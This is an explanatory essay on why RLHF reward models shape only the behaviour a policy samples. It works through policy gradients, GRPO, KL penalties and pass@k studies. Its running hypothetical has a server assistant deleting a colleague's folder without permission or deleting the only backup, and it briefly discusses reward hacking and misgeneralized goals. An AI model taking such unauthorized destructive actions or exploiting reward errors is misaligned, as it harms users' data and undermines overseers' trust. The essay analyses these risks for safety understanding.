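# Why a reward model can only teach a policy about behaviour the policy samples

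## How a reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. Developers collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. They then have the language model write responses to many requests, score each response with the reward model, and change the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model scores only responses that the language model writes during training, which limits what the reward model can teach.

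Suppose a company trains a language model to work as an assistant on its servers. The assistant could delete the only backup of the customer database, and the reward model would give a transcript of this a very low score. But the assistant never deletes the backup during training, so the reward model never scores such a transcript, and no such score is used to update the assistant's weights. The assistant may still delete the backup later, in a situation that training did not include.

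Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, which is the request plus anything else the model receives before it answers. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. For a chatbot this is a single answer, and for the server assistant it is a whole episode, including every command the assistant issues. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The base model is the policy before reinforcement learning began, usually a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions.

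### One training step

In each training step, the policy produces several responses to each prompt in a batch. It draws one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time according to its probabilities, so responses to the same prompt differ. The reward model scores each response, and the training code converts the score into an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than the average expected for that prompt. The code then adjusts the policy's weights to make tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable and those in responses with a negative advantage less probable. The next step uses new responses from the updated policy.

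The server assistant might give these four sampled responses to the prompt "The disk is nearly full, please free some space." The scores are invented.

| Response | Score | Advantage (score minus average) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Clears temporary files and reports what it removed | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| B. Compresses old log files | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| C. Lists the largest folders and asks which to remove | 0.6 | 0.0 |
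| D. Deletes a colleague's old project folder without asking | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The average score is 0.6. The update makes A more likely, B slightly more likely and D less likely, while C contributes nothing to it. Without subtracting the average, the update would push D up along with the rest, because all four scores are positive. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* lecture slides show that subtracting a constant leaves the update unchanged on average and can make it less noisy.

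Suppose the reward model would give −10 to another response, E, which deletes the backup. If the policy had drawn E instead of C, the average would have fallen to −2.05 and E would have had an advantage of −7.95, a far stronger push than any in the table. Even D would have had a positive advantage. But the policy did not draw E, so E's score had no effect on the update, which would have been the same if that score had been +10.

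E's probability can still change. Probabilities sum to one, so raising A's probability lowers that of other responses. All responses also depend on the same weights, so any update affects responses that the policy didn't sample. These effects may make E more or less likely, but they don't depend on E's own score.

### PPO, GRPO and verifiable rewards

For years the standard algorithm for this step was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between sampling from the policy and making several passes of optimization over the samples. During those passes the policy drifts away from the version that produced the samples, so PPO tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action and clips it, which removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on simulated robots and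 Atari games. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping the ratio to within 20 percent of 1 gave an average of 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy. To compute advantages, PPO also trains a value model, a network that predicts what score to expect. The value model learns from the same rollouts as the policy, so it adds no scores for behaviour outside them.

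For language models, the value model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value model with a simpler baseline, the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. The four-response example leaves out one step of GRPO, which is dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Here that is about 0.25, which gives +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. Some later variants drop the division, including Dr. GRPO, on which *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses per question from a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions and updated the policy once per batch. PPO and GRPO are both on-policy in the sense that they train on rollouts from the current policy or a very recent copy of it.

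A program can replace the reward model. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes a learned judge from a programmatic one, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check against a known answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method to his team's work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024, and credits DeepSeek R1 with making the method popular. The rest of the training loop stays the same: in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, a rule-based verifier supplies the scores and GRPO's formula turns them into advantages as before.

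Verifiable rewards make the limit easy to see, because the checker may have the correct answer stored in a file. Suppose the policy makes 64 attempts at a hard problem and all of them are wrong. Every score is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0, and the policy learns nothing about the correct answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups and keeps only those with at least one correct and one incorrect response. The limit therefore applies to good behaviour the policy fails to find as much as to bad behaviour it doesn't show.

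### The KL penalty and the optimum it defines

Pure score-chasing can wreck a language model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that without some restraint models often learn to output nonsensical text. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, commonly the base model. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

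$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term is the expected score of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy equals the base model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective averaged over prompts and writes the weight as $1/\eta$.

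The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute the formula back in and rearrange. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

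The optimum multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small $\beta$ lets the scores dominate, and a large one keeps the policy near the base model. Casper and colleagues cite work that interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior. In the invented scores above, A scores 10.9 higher than E, so with $\beta = 1$ the optimum makes E about $e^{10.9} \approx 54{,}000$ times rarer relative to A than it was in the base model.

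The formula therefore covers every response, including E, so in theory the reward model's low score for deleting the backup has the right effect on E's probability. But computing the formula directly would require scoring every possible response to every prompt, and there are far too many. Training instead approaches the optimum through steps like the one in the table, each of which uses scores only for the responses the policy sampled. If the policy never samples E, the score for E never contributes its factor of 54,000. The penalty term does not fix this, because it contains no scores. At best it keeps E near its base probability.

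Some developers drop the penalty. DeepSeek's researchers used it with a coefficient of 0.04, while the training in *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration, which means producing responses the policy does not already favour.

### Which responses receive a score

Lambert writes that a finished reward model "scores any piece of input text on how good it is". Someone could type out the backup deletion by hand and get a score for it. But the training loop runs the reward model only on rollouts.

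In an example from the Stanford slides, a simulated humanoid is learning to walk, and its reward is its forward velocity. The batch contains five attempts: the robot falls backwards, falls forwards, stands still, takes a small step and then falls backwards, or takes a large step back and a small one forward. The update will encourage the robot to fall forwards. The instructors use the example to show how noisy these updates are, but it also shows how they depend on what the robot tries. The velocity was measured without error, and steady walking would have earned a good reward, but none of the five attempts included it.

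Real reward models contain errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward model as only a proxy for human preferences, one that the policy can exploit wherever it is inaccurate. The paper adds that the problem worsens as the policy drifts away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The argument about sampling does not depend on these errors. It makes the generous assumption that the reward model's score matches the intended judgment on any response, in order to isolate what can go wrong even then. Casper and colleagues similarly separate problems with the reward model from problems with the policy, which can learn a poor solution even when the fitted reward accurately reflects human evaluations.

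### The argument in three premises

With that assumption in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The reward signal changes the policy only through sampled behaviour.
2. Much behaviour that matters is never sampled.
3. What the policy learns on sampled behaviour does not reliably settle how it behaves elsewhere.

Therefore an accurate reward model's judgment can fail to reach the policy.

Premise 1 is close to a fact about how the algorithms work. Changing the scores of unsampled responses and rerunning the update with the same rollouts would produce the same weights. The policy gradient, the formula behind the update, makes the point exact. The premise covers only training on the policy's own rollouts, so it doesn't apply when a developer writes an example of good behaviour and trains the model to imitate it.

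Premise 2 depends on how rare a behaviour is and how many responses are sampled. One pass through DeepSeek's 144,000 questions at 64 responses each produces about 9.2 million rollouts. A behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million responses, if its rate held steady, would have roughly a 91 percent chance of never appearing in that pass. Larger runs lower that chance, and it doesn't matter if a harmless rare behaviour is never sampled. Some behaviour appears only in situations that the training prompts do not contain, such as a server with a single backup, so more samples from the same prompts may not help. Training also tends to reduce the variety of the policy's responses, so a response that was uncommon at the start can become very rare later.

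Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3, and the other two premises would cause no problem without it. A neural network does not store a separate verdict for each response, so an update that makes one response less likely can also affect others. In the table, the update made D less likely, and D, like E, destroys something without permission. If the policy learns a general reluctance to delete things that people may need, it will also leave the backup alone, even though E was never scored. If it learns something narrower, such as avoiding folders with a colleague's name on them, it may still delete the backup. Both lessons fit the four scores equally well. Casper and colleagues count this second kind of failure among the fundamental limits of RLHF. Even when every reward in training is correct, a policy can learn to competently pursue a wrong goal that happened to be correlated with the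 right one.

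## How the policy gradient weights behaviour by its probability

Premise 1, that the reward signal changes the policy only through sampled behaviour, rests on the policy gradient. This formula gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected score fastest. It has two limits that are easy to confuse. First, a rare response may not appear among the rollouts, though drawing more rollouts makes it more likely to. Second, the formula multiplies each response's score by that response's probability, and more sampling doesn't remove that factor.

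### Deriving the gradient

Fix one prompt. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability the policy gives to response $y$, let $r(y)$ be its score, and let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights. The expected score and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi(y).$$

The gradient acts only on $\pi$, because the reward model's scores do not depend on the policy's weights. The sum runs over every possible response. Hundred-token answers from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already number $10^{500}$, so nobody can compute it directly. The log-derivative step gets around this. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and

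$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

The sum is now an average over responses drawn from the policy, so the training code estimates it by drawing $N$ responses, computing $r(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$ for each and taking the mean.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of algorithms on this step and called them REINFORCE. His rule changes each weight by the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a baseline $b$, and the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled output with respect to that weight. He proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times $\nabla J$. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output drops out of the average, because probabilities sum to one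 and so their gradients sum to zero.

Stanford's lecture slides describe the policy gradient as the gradient of imitation learning, weighted by reward. A model that learns to imitate a demonstration follows $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ for the demonstrated $y$. The policy gradient uses the policy's own responses instead, and the reward determines whether the update raises or lowers each response's probability, and how strongly.

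### The reward model supplies one number per response

In the formula, $r(y)$ is a single number that multiplies a direction that comes entirely from the policy. When the server assistant deletes a colleague's folder, the reward model returns only the number 0.2, with no better command and no information about what would have happened with a different folder.

The usual RLHF algorithms use the reward model only as a source of numbers, although it is a neural network and could be differentiated to show how the score would change if the response changed slightly. That would be information about responses the policy did not write. Williams examined this idea for networks in general. It works when the output is a smooth function of the network's parameters plus independent noise, as when a unit outputs a mean plus a random deviation. It fails for a unit that outputs either 0 or 1, because the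 slope of the reward at the sampled output need not be related to the slope needed to update the parameter. Text also consists of discrete tokens, which is why these algorithms do not use the reward model's gradient.

The KL penalty enters the gradient in the same way. Huang and colleagues subtract the penalty, $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))$, from the score and multiply $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ by the difference. So when training code estimates this gradient from samples, the penalty also acts only through the responses the policy samples.

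### How often a rare behaviour turns up

The estimate that training uses is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r(y_i)\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$, and a response that is not among the $N$ samples has no term in it. If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each independent rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

| Probability of the behaviour | 16 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts | 1 million rollouts |
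|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.00000001 | 0.000016% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If a behaviour has probability $p$ per rollout, it takes about $3/p$ rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of sampling it at least once. That is 3,000 rollouts for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and 300 million for a one-in-a-hundred-million behaviour. The formula assumes a constant $p$, but $p$ generally changes during training.

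The gradient estimate is unbiased even though some batches miss a response. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) shows that when a response with probability $p$ appears once in a batch of $N$, it contributes $1/(Np)$ times its average share of the gradient. For a one-in-a-million response and batches of 10,000, about 99 batches in 100 don't contain the response, and in the remaining one its contribution is 100 times too large.

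An update that is right on average can still train a policy badly. Kim and Barke tested this with a small simulated policy that initially produced the best responses, worth 1, about 60 percent of the time. In one condition, they drew training samples from a different sampler that favoured responses worth 0.5 and produced the best ones with a probability of about 0.00003. They reweighted each sample so that the expected update matched ordinary training exactly, and ran every setting 256 times. More than 80 percent of the reweighted runs ended with a reward below 0.9 when the batch size was 16, and 5.5 percent did when it was 256. Every run that sampled from the policy itself succeeded, at every batch size. They built the sampler to be poor, so the percentages don't carry over to real training runs, but the experiment isolates the cause because only the sampling differed.

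Williams had already described an extreme version. In a simple two-action learner with rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the expected update always favours the better action, but the learner can still settle permanently on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk with a drift, between two barriers that the walker cannot leave. A run of bad luck can carry the policy to the wrong barrier, after which it never samples the better action again.

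### Groups in which every score is the same

GRPO makes the sampling limit stricter because it learns from differences in score within a group of responses to the same prompt. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of GRPO's objective is then zero for every setting of the weights, so repeated passes over the same group don't help. If the developer uses a KL penalty, only the penalty contributes to the update from that group.

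If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 1.6 percent of the time, so more than 98 percent of such groups give no reward-driven update. Larger groups raise that chance only in proportion to their size. Kim and Barke calculate that with 128 rollouts and a success rate of one in ten thousand, about 98.7 percent of groups still give no such update.

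These empty groups are common in practice. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls the prompts that produce them zero-variance prompts. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run that trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with only four responses per group. Of the 800 groups logged, 69 percent produced no gradient, though that includes groups in which every answer was right, which matter less here. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the size of the GRPO gradient scales with the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. With scores of 0 and 1 this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 0.03 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. The paper describes this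 scaling favourably, as a natural curriculum that concentrates on problems at the edge of the policy's ability, but it also means that problems beyond that edge contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

A developer can avoid the exact zero by not subtracting the group average. *Gradient Starvation* proposes giving every correct response an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. The update from an all-wrong group then lowers the probability of all its responses, and some of the lost probability goes to the correct answer. The paper proves that, on average, these updates move the policy up the gradient of pass@$G$, the chance that at least one of $G$ attempts is correct. Pass@$G$ is the sighting formula with $p$ as the chance of a correct answer. The result looks like a counterexample to premise 1, since the policy moves towards a correct answer it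 did not sample. How far it moves depends on the second limit.

### Scoring every response at once

Even if the reward model scored all $10^{500}$ possible responses at every step and the training code computed the sum for $\nabla J$ exactly, each term would still be $\pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, with the response's probability $\pi(y)$ as a factor.

The effect is easiest to see in a policy that is just a table, with one adjustable number $z_a$, called a logit, for each response $a$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $p(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Raising $z_a$ changes $\log p(a)$ at the rate $1 - p(a)$ and the log-probability of every other response at the rate $-p(a)$. Putting these into the policy gradient gives

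$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = p(a)r(a)\big(1-p(a)\big) - p(a)\sum_{b \neq a} p(b)r(b) = p(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. The push on a response is its advantage times its probability.

Suppose the server assistant's average score is 0.6, and response A, which clears temporary files, has probability 0.3 and scores 0.9. A sixth response, F, finds the program that is filling the disk and fixes it. F scores a perfect 1.0 but has a probability of one in a million. The exact gradient is 0.09 on A's logit and 0.0000004 on F's. The reward model correctly ranks F above A, but the update still pushes A up about 225,000 times harder than F. Low probability also weakens the push against a harmful response, and a later section covers the consequences.

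A different update rule could make better use of the complete set of scores. The closed-form optimum in the previous section multiplies each response's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is the same for a rare response as for a common one with the same score. So the weighting by probability comes from gradient ascent on the expected score and does not apply to every way of learning from rewards.

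### How long a rare good action takes to learn

The smallest example has two actions. The good action earns 1 and has probability $p$, and the other earns 0, so the average score is $p$. The gradient on the good action's logit is $p(1-p)$ and on the other's it is $(1-p)(0-p) = -p(1-p)$. The gap between the logits therefore grows at the rate $2p(1-p)$. Under a softmax, $p$ changes at $p(1-p)$ times the rate at which the gap changes. Under continuous gradient ascent this gives

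$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The equation can be integrated exactly. Starting from $p_0$, the time to reach $p = 1/2$ is

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0}\right],$$

which is close to $1/(2p_0)$ when $p_0$ is small.

| Starting probability of the good action | Time to reach 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | about 500,000 |

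One unit of time is a learning rate of 1 applied for one step, or of 0.1 for ten. The calculation assumes perfect scores and no sampling error. A policy that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the good action has a gap of 13.8 logits to close, and one that starts at one in a hundred has a gap of 4.6. The first gap is about three times as large but takes more than 9,000 times as long to close, because the gradient contains a factor of $p$. Training by imitation on demonstrations of the good action does not have that factor, and the same calculation gives about 7 time units from one in a million.

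The two-action case also shows how a policy can learn from a group in which every sample is wrong. Under the +1/−1 rule, a sampled success raises the good action's logit by $1-p$ and happens with probability $p$. A sampled failure raises it by $p$ and happens with probability $1-p$. Successes and failures therefore each contribute half of the average increase. The policy can become more likely to take the good action without sampling it, because penalising the bad action raises the good action's logit. But when $p$ is one in a million, each failure raises that logit by only a millionth of a full step.

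GRPO's division by the standard deviation boosts hard problems, but it doesn't cancel the probability factor either. For 0/1 rewards and a group of 16, Kim and Barke show that GRPO's average update is the true gradient multiplied by about 1.87 when the policy succeeds half the time and 3.16 when it succeeds 5 percent of the time. The multiplier levels off at 3.75 as the success rate approaches zero, so it makes little difference when the gradient shrinks a thousandfold.

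The times in the table show how strongly learning depends on the starting probability, but they are a poor guide to the number of training steps a real model would need. The optimizers commonly used for language models rescale the update to each weight, which would speed up the toy example considerably because each logit there is a separate weight. In a language model, all responses share the same weights, so the optimizer rescales the sum of their contributions, and F's contribution to that sum is still 225,000 times smaller than A's.

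### Slow learning and failed learning

With exact gradients, the second limit slows learning. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, reports a proof that softmax policy gradient with a small enough constant learning rate eventually reaches the optimal policy. It adds that convergence becomes unreasonably slow when the optimal action has a probability close to zero. One remedy it covers is a penalty that keeps the probability of any action from getting too close to zero.

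Training usually gives no sign that the policy still rarely takes the good action. Huang and colleagues use a type of bound in which the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the current policy's, times the length of the gradient. In the two-action example the bound is exact. The shortfall is $1-p$, the ratio is $1/p$ and the gradient has length $\sqrt{2}\,p(1-p)$. When $p$ is one in a million, the gradient is almost zero, as it would be at the end of successful training, but the policy collects only a millionth of the available reward.

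Competition from mediocre actions slows learning further. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) ran exact gradients on a problem with three actions. When the best action started at 5 percent and a suboptimal rival at 1 percent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the two starting probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the rival and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. Both actions initially score above the average, but the rival gets a larger gradient because its probability is larger. As the rival takes over, the average score rises towards the rival's score, and the best action's gradient becomes a small advantage multiplied by a small probability.

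The logit of the best action can even fall during training. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a multi-step problem where this happens throughout an initial phase of training while the logits of two other actions rise, again with exact gradients. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single-step problem that starts from a good base model.

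### What happens to responses the policy did not sample

A softmax cannot raise one probability without lowering others, so every update also changes the probabilities of unsampled responses. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for one token position. If the sampled token $a$ has advantage $A$, its logit changes in proportion to $(1-\pi_a)A$, and the logit of every other token $b$ changes in proportion to $-\pi_b A$, where $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the tokens' probabilities. The other logits therefore fall when $A$ is positive and rise when it is negative.

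In a group, these side effects can cancel. For the table policy and four responses of the previous section, the advantages are +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4, which sum to zero, as advantages measured from a group average always do. The net change in an unsampled response's logit is minus its probability times that sum, so it is also zero. The response's probability still changes, because the updates to the sampled logits alter the total that the softmax divides by. If A, B, C and D start at 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, everything else shares the remaining 0.2, and the learning rate moves each sampled logit by its advantage, then every unsampled response becomes about 5.5 percent less likely. This includes both E, which deletes the backup, and F, which fixes the underlying fault, whatever their scores.

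At a single token position the advantages need not cancel, and a penalty can dominate. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, just under 0.2 and one in a million, and the policy samples the first and receives a penalty for it. To a first approximation, about two-thirds of the probability it loses goes to the second token and one-third to the third, while less than a millionth goes to the rare one. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, prove more generally that when a policy has a few dominant options, a penalty on one mainly moves probability to the others. They see this as useful because the alternatives to which a model already gives high probability may be other sound approaches to the problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that when good samples are scarce, penalties spread probability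 over many irrelevant tokens.

Premise 1 therefore needs careful wording, because the probability of an unsampled response can still change. The sampled gradient estimate contains no term for an unsampled response and does not use its score. In the average of that estimate, each response's score counts in proportion to the response's probability, so a larger sampling budget brings the estimate closer to an average that gives rare behaviour almost no weight.

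### Tokens, whole responses and kinds of behaviour

A response that the policy never produced in full may share most of its text with responses it did produce. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so an update acts at every position the policy passed through. In the server example, the commands that delete the colleague's folder and the backup begin with the same few characters. A penalty for deleting the folder makes that opening less likely, which makes deleting the backup less likely by the same proportion. But the command that clears temporary files may begin with those characters too, and rewarding it makes the opening more likely again. Where the commands diverge, the token that leads to the backup follows the rule above for unsampled tokens, regardless of where it leads.

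The episodic version of REINFORCE also applies a single reward, received at the end, to every step. Williams reported that this version learned especially slowly, and he attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps. GRPO normally does the same with the tokens of a response. When the assistant checks the disk usage, lists the folders and then deletes the wrong one, all three steps receive the same −0.4.

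How much behaviour counts as unsampled also depends on how finely behaviour is divided. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ as an exact text. By that standard nearly every response is unsampled, and the premise would be true but uninteresting. The useful $p$ is the combined probability of all responses that amount to the same behaviour, such as every transcript in which the assistant deletes the only backup, however it words its commands. *On the Global Convergence Rates* makes a similar adjustment when several actions tie for best, replacing the probability of the optimal action with the total probability of all the optimal actions.

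The choice affects how well the table of logits represents a language model. A policy with a separate logit for every complete response would learn almost nothing from RLHF, because it would hardly ever sample the same response twice. Language models learn from RLHF because the same weights produce all their responses.

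## Whether reinforcement learning finds behaviour the base model rarely produces

Premise 2 holds that much important behaviour never appears among the rollouts. If training regularly found solutions that the base model almost never writes, that would count against the premise, at least for behaviour that earns a high score. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so researchers can draw thousands of responses to each problem and count the correct ones.

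### Why exploration is sparse

Reinforcement learning has taught programs to play Go and Atari games from scratch. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that language is harder because the number of possible responses is exponentially larger. A policy with random weights would almost never write anything that earns a reward. Developers avoid this by starting from a pretrained model, which already writes sensible text, but the pretrained model's probabilities then determine which responses the policy tries. Most responses that are very unlikely under the pretrained model are nonsense, so the policy rarely earns a reward for trying them.

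When a program checks only the final answer, the single score also gives no partial credit. An answer with nine correct steps and one wrong one scores 0, the same as gibberish.

PPO and GRPO add no search beyond sampling each token at random, and they sample few responses per problem. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems. Each step used 128 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, so a run of 450 steps samples about 230 responses per problem. If a solution's probability stayed at one in 10,000 throughout the run, it would have about a 2 percent chance of appearing among them.

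### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues measure how readily a policy produces the best responses. For a prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ be the set of responses with the highest possible score. The response coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right].$$

The fraction is the average number of draws needed to see one of the best responses to $x$, and the expectation averages it over prompts. Despite the name, a larger number means worse coverage. Suppose the server assistant gives a best response half the time on one prompt, a tenth of the time on another and once in a million draws on a third. The average numbers of draws are 2, 10 and 1,000,000, so the response coverage is about 333,000, nearly all of it due to the third prompt.

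Best-of-$N$ sampling is a simple alternative to training in which the developer draws $N$ responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that none of them is a best response is at most $\mathcal{C}/N$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the base model's coverage, so a model with a coverage of 6 needs at most 600 draws per prompt to bring that chance down to 1 percent. Huang and colleagues ask which training algorithms can learn with a comparable number of draws. The ordinary policy gradient isn't guaranteed to, because it draws from the current policy, whose coverage can get much worse during training.

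The measure covers only the best responses. A policy could have excellent coverage and still delete the backup once in a million episodes.

### The optimum compared with what sampling finds

The closed-form optimum from the first section can give a response a high probability even when training has almost no chance of sampling it. Suppose the one correct response to a prompt has a base probability of one in a million, it scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 0.05$. The optimum multiplies the correct response's probability, relative to the others, by $e^{1/0.05} = e^{20}$, which is about 485 million. Its share of the probability becomes

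$$\pi^* = \frac{10^{-6}\, e^{20}}{10^{-6}\, e^{20} + (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx \frac{485.2}{486.2} \approx 0.998.$$

Moving nearly all the probability onto a one-in-a-million response produces a divergence of about $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. The penalty is then $0.05 \times 13.8 = 0.69$, less than the reward of 1, so the move would raise the objective. But 10,000 rollouts on that prompt have only about a 1 percent chance of containing the response. In the other 99 percent of cases every score is 0, and training gets no information about the response.

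| Base probability of the correct response | Probability at the optimum | Chance that 10,000 rollouts contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 99.998% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.00000001 | 83% | 0.01% |
| 0.0000000001 | 4.6% | 0.0001% |

The last column assumes that the probability stays at its base value. In the last row, even the optimal policy rarely produces the correct response, because the penalty for making that response common would exceed the reward.

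With scores of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, which is at least 1. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that this optimum therefore never lowers a model's chance of solving a problem, however many attempts the model gets. So if a trained model has really lost the ability to solve problems that its base model could solve, its training did not end at this optimum.

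### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Researchers measure what a model can reach by sampling with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a sample of $n$ responses to a problem contains $c$ correct ones, the standard estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that include a correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5 percent and pass@8 is about 77 percent.

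The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, grows. For example, a base model might solve each problem on 5 percent of attempts, while a trained version always solves 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 80 percent to 5. With 256 attempts, it still solves 80 percent, but the base model solves nearly every problem.

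Yue and colleagues found curves of this kind when they compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and got 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a quantitative reasoning benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. Two models known for strong results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and also lost the lead. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and visual mathematics.

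They also followed one GRPO run from start to finish:

| Problem set | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, test problems | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

After training, the policy solved slightly fewer problems within 256 attempts than before, even on the problems it had trained on. On the 821 test problems, it solved about 43 fewer.

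Some of the paper's results don't support its description of base models as consistently ahead at large $k$. In a comparison of six algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at $k = 256$, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the model trained with Reinforce++ was ahead on all three problem sets. These leads are small and could be noise, but so could some of the base model's leads. The data support a more modest claim, that training greatly raised the success rate on one attempt and left the set of problems the model could solve given many attempts about the same or somewhat smaller.

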